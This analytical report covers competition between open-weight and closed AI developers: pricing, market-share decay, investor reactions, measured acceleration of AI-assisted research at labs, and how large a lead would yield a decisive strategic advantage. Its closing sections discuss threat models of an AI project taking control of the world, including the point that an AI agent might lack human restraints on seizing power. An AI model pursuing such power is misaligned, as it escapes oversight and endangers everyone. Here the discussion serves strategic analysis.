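Kimi K3's tokens cost 40% less than those of Opus 4.8, but the whole job cost only 35% less because Kimi K3 used about 8% more tokens. It also generated them at little more than half the speed. The saving was much larger with DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. R1 cost $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens, 96% less than the $15 and $60 charged for OpenAI's o1-preview, a model of similar ability.

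The last few points on the index are the most expensive. Fable 5 scored three points more than the open-weight Kimi K3 and cost 2.3 times as much to run. (Mozilla advertises Kimi K3 at 30% of Fable 5's price, which is true per token, but running the whole index on it cost 43% as much.) GLM-5.2, also open-weight, scored six points less than Kimi K3 and cost 71% less. xAI's Grok 4.5, a closed model slightly weaker than Kimi K3, ran the index for $640, less than either open-weight model in the table.

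### How quickly a model loses its market

Customers leave a model when a better one appears. Zhang and colleagues measured how fast this happens by reconstructing 138 weeks of sales on OpenRouter, from February 2024 to October 2026, for 358 versions of models from 41 developers. They then followed 62 frontier versions, each among the top tenth of available models by ability when it appeared.

The typical frontier version lost half its share of the marketplace's revenue within 12 weeks of its launch period, and 96% of it within a year. Another closed laboratory has typically matched a new leader after a similar time, three months.

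To explain the speed, Zhang and colleagues estimated how buyers choose between models. In their formula:

weekly loss of share = θ × weekly growth in rivals' ability

The growth is an average across rivals, weighted by market share. How strongly buyers respond to ability, written as θ (theta), is estimated at 2.74 for each standard deviation, a unit based on how much ability varies among models on sale. At the same price, a model one standard deviation better would have about 15 times the sales. Halving a model's price would multiply its sales by only about 1.6. The estimated effect of price is probably too low, because expensive models may have advantages that the data don't show. Even so, the estimates suggest that these buyers care more about ability than about price.

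This is evidence that a lead increases market share, and that the benefit ends soon after the lead does. About four fifths of the lost share went to newer models from other developers, or two thirds under a different definition of the frontier. Between a tenth and a third went to the same developer's newer models, depending on the assumptions. Price cuts explained almost none of the loss.

The rivals that took market share include closed models as well as open ones, so the study doesn't show that open-weight models in particular destroy the value of closed ones. In the theory, open-weight models matter because they are an alternative that keeps improving. As long as they got better, every closed developer would lose customers to them, even if all closed developers stopped work.

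Fast market growth also offsets some of the revenue a version loses as its share falls. Revenue on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold over a typical version's first year, and the median frontier version still on sale after a year earned only 8% less than at the start. But OpenRouter has grown faster than the largest developers. If it had grown only as fast as they did, the median fall would have been 67 to 78%.

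OpenRouter attracts developers who want the option to switch, and it leaves out large companies with negotiated contracts, so these rates probably overstate how fast the whole market switches. The rates also differ by type of work. A frontier model's share halves in nine weeks in programming and in seven months in role-play, but doesn't fall at all in translation. Buyers seem to switch to the best model for work where a better model makes a visible difference.

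### How investors reacted to DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3

Share prices reflect how investors expected a narrower lead to affect profits. Taboga compared closing prices on the first and last days of a period around each of the two Chinese releases. Markets reacted to R1 only some days after its release, once the first analyses and usage figures had spread.

| | DeepSeek-R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
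|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 (large American companies) | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| MiniMax | no data | −17.1% |
| Z.ai | no data | −35.1% |

Nvidia lost 17% of its value on Monday, January 27, 2025. DeepSeek had reported spending so little on R1's training that investors expected frontier models to need less computing power, and AI companies to buy fewer of Nvidia's chips.

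Nvidia's sales instead kept growing. The company took in $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 and $82 billion in the three months to April 2026. Cheaper tokens led customers to use many more of them, and reasoning models and agents need more tokens for each task. Economists call it the Jevons paradox when using a resource more efficiently increases its total use.

Kimi K3 added another good supplier but brought no comparable news about costs, since Moonshot priced it close to the American models. Moonshot's Chinese competitors Z.ai and MiniMax, which sold similar models and had few other businesses, suffered the heaviest losses. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had been the best open-weight model until Kimi K3's release. Contracts linked to the future share prices of Anthropic and OpenAI fell by only 1.8% and 5.0% respectively, though these contracts trade on cryptocurrency exchanges and their prices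 may be unreliable. This suggests that investors saw Kimi K3 as a bigger threat to other trailing developers than to the leaders.

Taboga warns against attributing the figures to the releases alone. Companies were reporting their earnings during both periods, and in July 2026 chip shares were already falling and the war between the United States and Iran had escalated. The study doesn't adjust for these influences. The contrast between Z.ai and the rest is so large that Kimi K3 probably contributed to it, but the smaller differences could easily have other causes.

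*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) examines 47 model releases between late 2022 and 2025, of which 23 were open-weight and 24 closed. It tracks the yields on US government bonds, the annual return to an investor who buys them, from 15 trading days before each release to 15 after. Long-term yields fell by about 0.10 percentage points around the median closed release and rose by about the same amount around the median open-weight one.

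In standard theory, long-term yields rise when people expect faster growth, because people who expect to be richer have less reason to save. Yields also rise when people think a catastrophe is more likely. So the results could mean that investors expect AI to affect the economy more when every firm can run and adapt it. They could also mean that firms borrow more when they can build on open weights. Björkegren doesn't claim to know which explanation is right.

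Yields moved differently around open and closed model releases, but Björkegren found no meaningful difference according to how close a model was to the frontier, so the results show little about the value of being ahead. The evidence is also weak. Each release has a window of 31 trading days, and with 47 releases in under three years, an average day falls within about two windows. Björkegren adjusts for this overlap but has to assume that the timing of releases is unrelated to other news affecting bonds. In some tests, the rise around open-weight releases was also hard to distinguish from the general trend.

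### Are models becoming a commodity?

If AI models are becoming a commodity like wheat, buyers will soon consider them the same whoever sells them and choose the cheapest. A lead of a few months will then earn very little.

Matt Rogers, who runs the household-technology company Mill, told Axios that some open models "are as good without the price tag" (*Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, 2026). Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* describes the cost of switching between Anthropic's and OpenAI's programming tools as minimal, and lists hosts of cheap open models among its fastest-growing vendors. According to Taboga, the start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. Kharazian found that the average price of a million tokens fell by 21% in one month in autumn 2026.

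The spending data point the other way. In October, 69.5% of the spending in Kharazian's analysis went to the most capable families of models from Anthropic and OpenAI, up from 67.7% in September. Anthropic charges twice as much for Fable 5 as for Opus 4.8, so it has been able to raise the price of its best model while the number of cheaper models grew. Its existing customers are also spending more. Sacra puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900%, which means that customers from a year earlier were spending nine times as much. In June, PitchBook (2026) had estimated 140%, with an upper bound of 170%.

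Falling average prices are weaker evidence for the commodity argument than they seem. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the price of a given level of ability falls by about 71% a year. It falls because developers release new models that offer more for the money. Sellers seldom cut the price of a model already on sale, and two heavily used models became more expensive. Buyers who choose the newest model may therefore pay as much as before and get a better product.

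Anthropic has faced some pressure on prices. Lower prices on new versions and contract discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, or 3.5% of third-quarter revenue. Total revenue still rose by $5.4 billion over the same period.

Both arguments are probably right about different kinds of work. Abilities that were rare a year ago are becoming a commodity, and so is the routine work that needs nothing better. Customer service's share of the spending that Ramp classifies rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, and Kharazian expects it to favour fast, cheap models. Programming still brings in most of the money, and its buyers move to better models within weeks. The danger for the leaders is that work that needs the best models stops growing. Engineering teams were already spending less in October than in the summer.

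#### What buyers pay for besides ability

The leaders could also earn revenue for reasons that have little to do with being a few months ahead. Taboga argues that customers buy a service that includes more than the model, and that developers of open-weight models give away only the model.

Buyers may be paying for something other than the best model, and products are the clearest example. In August, Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' own tests, yet they kept using Fable 5 for their daily work. They give two reasons: Anthropic has built better products around its model, and tests are an imperfect guide to real work. The second reason is still consistent with buyers paying for the best model, since it suggests that Fable 5 may still have been better.

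OpenAI's strength is distribution. ChatGPT is the most popular AI product among consumers, many of whom are unlikely to notice when a rival gains a few points on an index. Anthropic reaches many of its customers through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which already have contracts with large companies.

Banks, hospitals and governments also need a supplier they can hold responsible for mistakes and data handling, and a downloaded model doesn't come with one. In Mozilla's survey, 26% of developers named security, privacy or compliance as an obstacle to using open models, 27% named the cost of computing, and only 17% named model quality. Mozilla has reason to stress obstacles that better software could remove, but the answers fit its finding that developers try open models more often than they put them into products.

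Computing capacity limits how much a developer can earn, even from a good model. Moonshot had to turn away new subscribers because it lacked capacity. Anthropic accepted an operating loss to keep serving its customers and has committed about $895 billion to future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure.

None of these studies separates the value of a better model from other reasons to buy it, such as products, contracts and trust. Zhang and colleagues' result is the strongest evidence that ability itself attracts buyers, because OpenRouter's customers can switch models by editing one line of text and get much the same service whichever they choose. Those customers moved quickly to better models. The other reasons matter more to large companies, so the lead probably explains less of the revenue from them.

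### One company or the leading group

Anthropic and OpenAI took 89% of AI start-ups' revenue in May 2026, according to the headline of The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI’s Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%*. The figure excludes Google, Meta and other established companies, but it shows how little the fast followers earn. Taboga reports annual revenue of about $300 million for Moonshot in June, when its best model was about five months behind. Anthropic's run rate in late May was $47 billion, more than 150 times as much. Moonshot's revenue is low partly because it chose to release its models' weights, which lets anyone host the models and keep the revenue.

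Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has had a comparably secure position. OpenAI was first in revenue, in business customers and on the index, but had lost the lead in all three by the summer of 2026. Anthropic's new lead in revenue depends on a few buyers. Its five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of the year. In Ramp's data, 1% of businesses supply 80% of the revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI, and most of those customers are venture-backed technology, finance and technical-services firms. Such firms can change supplier quickly, and they may all cut spending at once if investors stop funding them.

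When customers abandon an old model, the developer still carries ability over into its next models. Zhang and colleagues estimate that this ability loses 39 to 50% of its value a year, compared with 96% for a single model version. A company can therefore stay in the leading group for years if it keeps releasing better models, although each model earns well for only a few months.

The group's members can also change. Fewer than 1% of businesses in Ramp's data paid Anthropic in mid-2023, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption*. SpaceXAI reached 6.3% in October 2026, up 2.2 points in a month. Kharazian expects it to grow as Anthropic did and force both leaders to lower their prices.

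## Whether AI-assisted research makes the lead grow

Followers have mostly stayed within months of the frontier since 2024, but AI-assisted research could widen the gap. A laboratory with a better model may do its research faster, build the next model before its followers can, and use that model to speed up its research further.

AI-assisted research lengthens a lead only if three conditions hold. First, AI has to speed up the leader's overall progress a great deal, because a leader that improves 1.2 times as fast as a follower adds only two months to its lead each year. Second, the help has to come from models that rivals can't use. Third, the leader has to keep its discoveries secret, or followers will copy them.

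### How much faster researchers would have to work

A laboratory's programmers can work much faster without its models improving much faster, because research also needs computing power for experiments and training. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that when AI makes engineers 1.6 times as fast, overall progress becomes only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from a doubling of overall progress. Suppose that better methods and more training compute normally contribute equally, and that training compute keeps growing at its usual rate. The extra progress must then come entirely from methods, which have to improve three times as fast as before. Finding better methods takes both research work and experiments, and Cotra uses a simple formula in which the two matter equally:

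pace of new methods ∝ √(research work × computing power for experiments)

With no extra computing power, tripling the pace of new methods takes nine times as much research work, the top of Cotra's range of four to nine. The figure rises to about ten once progress has been fast for some months, because laboratories use up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra calls the figure very uncertain, but it shows why doubling the pace of progress would be remarkable.

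### What METR found at Anthropic

The research group METR has had the best outside view of a laboratory's speed, because a small METR team spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal records and interviewed about 15 employees. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks have clear instructions and gradable results. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised if the speedup were near 1.3 times or 3 times.

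The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It includes unreleased models, which METR dated by the day most employees could use them. METR did not test those models itself.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
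| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The second row shows how much the result depends on other assumptions, such as how task difficulty is distributed. METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. The lower figure in the last row could mean that Anthropic's early scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress. It could also mean that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

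METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

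Outsiders can't check the 80%, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also saw no clear bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

The public figures on individual productivity are much larger and much less useful. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. This is close to Cotra's figure of ten, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic report in May for its small sample and framing, among other problems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each produced eight times as much code in the second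 quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

#### A leader pulling away, or a late arrival

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous writer's page of comments, offers a different explanation for Anthropic's acceleration. OpenAI's progress on the ECI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's progress did not speed up similarly until late 2025. Anthropic may have begun to benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI. If so, METR measured Anthropic catching up with a rival's method, and the acceleration is not evidence of feedback from AI-assisted research.

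This fits the start of the acceleration, and METR agrees that factors other than AI mattered then. The disagreement is about 2026, for which METR relied on non-public evidence.

Anthropic's models may have improved in one jump, which would add to a lead once, or begun to improve faster, which would add to it every month. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's chart and found that a jump at Claude Mythos, followed by a pace 1.63 times the earlier one, also fits well. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview to human research, so feedback from AI-assisted research may explain only the later, smaller part of the change. The public models alone could fit a jump with no change of pace, but Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models rule that out.

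Well-specified tasks may also make progress look better than it is. Epoch AI found that progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models on three of four measures. The exception was based on WeirdML, which gives models five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, possibly because developers had not trained their models for such conditions. Research may involve a lot of work that models have not been trained for, and faster progress on ordinary benchmarks would help less with that work.

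### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, includes a formal test for AI-driven acceleration. As Cotra describes it, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI doing research rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

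Anthropic's position changed within three months. In August, its public risk report put the speed-up from AI below a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two and said a higher figure was plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the threshold. In early November, Anthropic told investors in a share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November it amended the filing to say that it had.

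Anthropic based that statement on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The statement therefore doesn't independently confirm METR's estimate. But it does show that Anthropic, which can see the evidence it redacted, expects a large speed-up.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

OpenAI's figures concern pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly it predicts:

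loss = −average of ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a sample of the company's own code that it had kept out of training. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 37%, 40% and 47% for the right token.

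Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the old pace and just under one at the new pace.

A sevenfold change in loss does not mean that research became seven times faster. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model known as Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If a backlog of ordinary human research caused the drop in loss, progress should slow once OpenAI has used up that backlog. gw treats this as the explanation to rule out first, and it fits the timing well.

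The measurement may also be unreliable. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the sample of code was small and that OpenAI has changed how it divides text into tokens, which can change the loss. Loss also doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar losses, but reasoning made GPT-5.2 far more capable.

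Neither the ECI nor MCI, another capability index, shows a comparable break in trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation of 5 December that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens. A model that predicts text better but gains less from long reasoning could improve more in loss than in test scores. Until someone tests this idea, the loss record is good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved quickly in 2026, but weak evidence that AI caused the improvement. Pachocki wrote of a possible avalanche of pretraining advances as soon as 2027, so the largest effect OpenAI has in mind has not happened yet.

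### Google DeepMind's steady pace

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that its own progress had not sped up significantly, according to the news site Decrypt. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The company credited Gemini 4 Argon's unusually high score to more computing power and investment.

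In an interview on 29 November, reported by The News International, the Google DeepMind executive Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. His claim and the steady index could both be true if the effect appeared only in the newest work, or if AI did much of the research while other sources of progress slowed, leaving the total pace unchanged. For the period up to October, the index is better evidence than a general remark in an interview.

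The contrast with Anthropic could still support the feedback argument. *My picture of the present in AI* rates Google DeepMind's models as substantially worse than Anthropic's at coding and AI research, and weaker assistants should speed up research less. But it also says that most of Google DeepMind's staff may be using Anthropic's models under a computing deal. In that case, the speed-up would come from a model that a rival can also use.

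### A leader that doubles its pace

Even a large speed-up would take time to appear in the usual estimates of the lag. Suppose a follower is six months behind, and the leader doubles its pace at month 0 while the follower continues as before. Each point in this table equals one month's progress at the old pace.

| Month | Leader's level | Follower's level | Capability gap | Backward-looking lag |
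|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 points | 6 months |
| 3 | 12 | 3 | 9 points | 6 months |
| 6 | 18 | 6 | 12 points | 6 months |
| 12 | 30 | 12 | 18 points | 9 months |
| 24 | 54 | 24 | 30 points | 15 months |

The capability gap begins to widen at once and has doubled by month 6. The backward-looking lag, which counts back to when the leader was where the follower is now, hasn't changed by then. For the first six months the follower is passing levels that the leader reached before it sped up. At month 12 the follower has 12 points, which the leader reached at month 3, so the lag is nine months. From month 6 onwards:

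lag = month − (month − 6) / 2 = month / 2 + 3

A steady lag therefore doesn't rule out that the leader has recently pulled away. If the follower is six months behind, the lag doesn't reflect what the leader has done in those six months. The leader's rate of progress and the gap in points would show the change sooner, but outsiders would see it only if the leader released its new models instead of keeping them for internal use.

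The model can also rule out some breakaways. If Anthropic had doubled its pace in October 2025, a follower that was then four months behind and kept its old pace would have been nine months behind by early December 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was only three months behind on the Progress Index, so either Anthropic's public models did not speed up that much or Moonshot sped up too. A doubling that began in July 2026 is much harder to rule out, because by December it would have added only a month to a three-month lag, less than the usual swing between one open-weight release and the next.

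### If followers speed up too

Followers also use AI for research, so the assumption that they stay at their old pace is probably too strong. The result depends on how much they speed up and when:

| Follower's pace | Lag at month 12 | Gap at month 12 | Lag at month 24 | Gap at month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 9 months | 18 points | 15 months | 30 points |
| Rises by half at month 0 | 6 months | 12 points | 9 months | 18 points |
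| Doubles at month 6 | 6 months | 12 points | 6 months | 12 points |
| Doubles at month 0 | 3 months | 6 points | 3 months | 6 points |

The case in which the follower doubles its pace at month 6 deserves the most attention, because by then its model is as good as the leader's was at month 0. If a model that good is enough to double the pace of research, the follower should speed up just as the leader did. It would repeat the leader's path six months later, so the lag would never grow, however much the leader accelerated.

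Feedback alone therefore doesn't lengthen a lead in months. The leader must also improve faster at a given level of ability than the follower does when it reaches that level. It could do so with more computing power or with methods the follower doesn't know.

Followers may not have to wait for their own models. Anthropic and OpenAI sell theirs, so an American rival can use a new model for research as soon as it is released. The leader has exclusive use only from the start of internal use until public release, perhaps 105 days for the Mythos class. Chinese laboratories can't buy Claude directly, but they can use Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2. How much these models speed up the followers' research is unknown, since METR has published no comparable assessment of a Chinese developer.

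#### Computing power

Experiments may become the bottleneck once AI can write code and propose ideas almost without limit. In Brinsa's example, an experiment takes an afternoon to set up but must still wait for a training run. If so, using AI to improve AI would speed up research for a while, and then the pace would level off.

Whether it levels off depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a common test for the case in which AI does all the software research and the number of chips is fixed:

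r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

If efficiency doubles, the same chips can do twice as much AI research. When r is above 1, that extra research more than makes up for the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so each doubling comes sooner than the last. When r is below 1, each doubling takes longer.

Past data may make r look too high, because some methods work much better in larger training runs. In Davidson's invented example, a company's new methods seem about 3.3 times as efficient as the old ones when tested with this year's computing power, but only 2.5 times with last year's. During a rapid takeoff, computing power would grow too slowly to provide the extra benefit. Davidson thinks the error is small in practice and asks companies to publish the data that would show how large it is. The test also assumes full automation, which no laboratory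 had reached by October 2026. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

A shortage of chips would slow the feedback loop in which the leader's AI helps build better AI, but could still favor the leader over its followers. AI systems that do research also run on chips, so a laboratory with ten times the computing power can run more of them and test more of their ideas. By Cotra's formula, a follower with a tenth of the AI research work and a tenth of the computing power for experiments would find new methods at a tenth of the leader's pace.

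Followers that spend about a tenth as much as the leaders on computing have stayed only months behind, partly because they can copy methods instead of discovering them. Secrecy is therefore especially important to the argument that AI-assisted research makes the lead grow. Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". OpenAI accepted that publishing its models' losses would show competitors where it stood, but competitors can't learn from a loss figure how to reach it. If AI-assisted research produces more methods that never appear in a paper or a public product, followers will have to find those methods themselves, with far fewer chips.

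## How much lead a decisive strategic advantage would need

The most extreme result of a growing lead would be a decisive strategic advantage. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defines this as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for an AI project to take control of the whole world, whether or not it does so.

The argument that a lead of some months could become a decisive strategic advantage has two steps. The lead multiplied by the rate of progress gives a gap in capability. The leader then has to turn that gap into power before its rivals catch up or respond.

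### Takeoff length and past technology races

Bostrom argues that how much lead a project needs depends on the length of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before a second one starts. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time, and none may get far enough ahead to gain a decisive strategic advantage. A takeoff of months or a few years could lead to either outcome.

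To see what leads are realistic, Bostrom estimated how long the nearest rival took to match the first country in each of six strategic technologies of the twentieth century.

| Technology | Months until the nearest rival had it |
|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | 36 |
| Satellite launch | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | 4 |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | 60 |

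The three shorter lags are similar to those between AI laboratories since 2024.

A leader can win even if the takeoff lasts longer than its lead. In a hypothetical example from Bostrom, a project takes nine months to get from human-level AI to the crossover, the point after which the AI does most of the work of improving itself. It takes three more months to far exceed the combined intelligence of humanity. A rival starts six months after the leader, so when the leader finishes at month 12, the rival is still three months away from the crossover.

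In this example, the lead only has to be longer than the fast final phase, which lasts three months. Since reasoning models arrived, rivals with closed models have taken about three months on average to match a new leader, so a typical lead would be about as long as that phase.

Bostrom expects copying to limit a leader's advantage only while followers stay close. He compares a follower to a racing cyclist who is sheltered from the wind by the leader but loses that shelter by falling too far behind. When OpenAI introduced reasoning models, DeepSeek's strong base model kept it close enough to benefit from OpenAI's progress.

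A leader with a decisive advantage might not use it. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and Bostrom thinks it may have had a decisive military advantage or been able to get one. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann favoured threatening or launching a first strike. The American government instead proposed in 1946 to put nuclear technology under an international agency, but Stalin rejected the plan.

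Bostrom writes that several things restrain people in this position: moral limits, reluctance to take unprecedented gambles, and the fear that after their group seizes power, a smaller group within it will push them out. An AI system acting as a single agent might have none of these restraints. A large enough technological lead would also let anyone take power with less harm. A country that could disarm all others without killing anyone would be more tempted to use its lead than the United States was in 1945.

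### Can a gradual takeoff produce a winner?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised an objection in a guest section of *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter. New technologies usually spread, because their inventors gain more by selling them than by hoarding them. A small group with better technology will still do further research more slowly than the rest of the world, unless the technology makes up for the group's size. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else.

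Christiano (2018) argues in *Takeoff speeds* that someone will build a slightly worse version of a very advanced AI before anyone builds the better one, because the worse version is easier to build. It would already transform the economy and provide almost as much military capability as the better AI. The first developer of the better AI would therefore face rivals who already had something close to it.

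The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo accepted this picture for the sake of argument and still thought one project could win. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), he assumes that AI will resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times as fast. He argues that a 30-year lead would have been enough to take over the world in the industrial era, and gives the Germany of 1939 about a 90% chance of winning a war against the entire world of 1910. A three-year lead should therefore be enough if technology moves 10 times as fast, and a lead of less than four months if it moves 100 times as fast.

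Kokotajlo expected that a leading project could keep such a lead because leaks and spying depend on people and wouldn't speed up as much as research. Investors could also support the project while it kept its discoveries to itself. He put the chance that a single project would gain the ability to take over at 30% or more, even in Christiano's kind of future.

*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* withdrew a central step of its author's original argument. That step treated a lead in ideas as if it were a lead in time. If everyone discovers ideas ten times as fast, a project needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay three years ahead.

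Kokotajlo explains this with two cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. If both accelerate in the same way, the distance between them grows but the second car stays three seconds behind. If most of the acceleration instead comes from a wind that pushes both cars at once, the distance still grows a little, but the gap in seconds shrinks. The wind stands for public research, which helps every project at the same time. A leader that makes only a small share of the world's discoveries will therefore lose most of its lead, measured in months, when progress speeds up.

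### When a four-month lead means 1.74 times and when it means 256

Time horizons show how much this correction matters. On Mozilla's trend lines, closed models double their time horizons every 5.5 months and open-weight models are 4.4 months behind. The advantage is:

ratio of time horizons = 2^(pace × lead ÷ doubling time)

At the current pace, a 4.4-month lead is 0.8 of a doubling in task length, so the leader can do tasks 1.74 times as long as its follower can. At ten times that pace, the same lead would be eight doublings, or a factor of 256. If the follower could do 12-hour tasks, the leader could do 3,072-hour tasks, about a year and a half of full-time work.

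The larger number depends heavily on the doubling time. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a detailed fictional scenario, cites METR's doubling times of seven months for 2019 to 2024 and four months after that. At ten times the pace, the factor is 78 with a seven-month doubling time and 2,048 with a four-month one.

The result depends even more on how soon the follower speeds up. The factor of 256 applies only if the follower is still 4.4 months behind after progress has sped up. The table below shows what happens if the leader's pace rises tenfold and the follower's does the same after some delay. The doubling time before the change is 5.5 months.

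| The follower speeds up | Ratio of time horizons afterwards | Lag afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| On the same day | 1.74 | 13 days |
| 1 month later | 5.4 | 1.3 months |
| 2 months later | 17 | 2.2 months |
| 4.4 months later | 256 | 4.4 months |

In the "On the same day" row, the follower speeds up as soon as the leader does, which is the extreme case of Kokotajlo's wind analogy. This could happen if the leader sold its new model immediately and every laboratory used it for research. The lag in months would nearly disappear, but the capability gap would not change. In the last row, as in the analogy of the two identical cars, the follower gets no help from the leader and speeds up only when its own model is as good as the leader's was at the start.

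The leader can influence which of these happens. Each month in which it alone has the faster pace adds 1.6 doublings to the gap, so keeping a model for internal use would be worth far more than it is now. If the pace had been tenfold and outsiders had begun 4.4 months behind, the nine weeks between Anthropic's limited launch of Mythos Preview and its public release of Claude Fable 5 would have produced a gap of about 19-fold. METR's estimate for Anthropic was about twofold, and at that pace even a full 4.4-month lead produces only a threefold gap.

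### Which measured leads would be long enough

In "The Free World Must Prevail," a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner compares a lead in superintelligence to the American-led coalition's technological lead in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, but the coalition's military technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000.

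Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, and concludes that a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's advantage in the Gulf War. The arithmetic roughly supports this. At ten times the old pace, a lead of two to three years equals 20 to 30 years of progress, but a one-year lead would need at least 20 times the old pace to reach that range. He adds that a lead of only months might be enough if AI goes from human level to far beyond it in that time.

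In *AI 2027*, the fictional American company OpenBrain starts three to nine months ahead of its competitors, and the Chinese company DeepCent is about six months behind in mid-2026. Those guesses were fairly close to the measured lags, though the average lag for closed rivals is at the bottom of the three-to-nine-month range.

In the scenario, OpenBrain's lead then gets shorter in time while the capability gap grows. By September 2027, DeepCent is only two months behind, but OpenBrain makes as much progress in algorithms each week as ordinary research would in a year. At that pace, a two-month lead would be worth more than eight years of ordinary research.

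The next table compares these assumptions with the twelve times a laboratory has taken first place since GPT-4, and shows how long each lead went unmatched by another closed laboratory.

| Assumption | Lead needed | Measured leads long enough |
|---|---|---|
| Technology moves 10 times as fast as in the industrial era (Kokotajlo) | 3 years | 0 of 12 |
| Military progress of a century in under a decade (Aschenbrenner) | 1 to 3 years | 0 of 12 |
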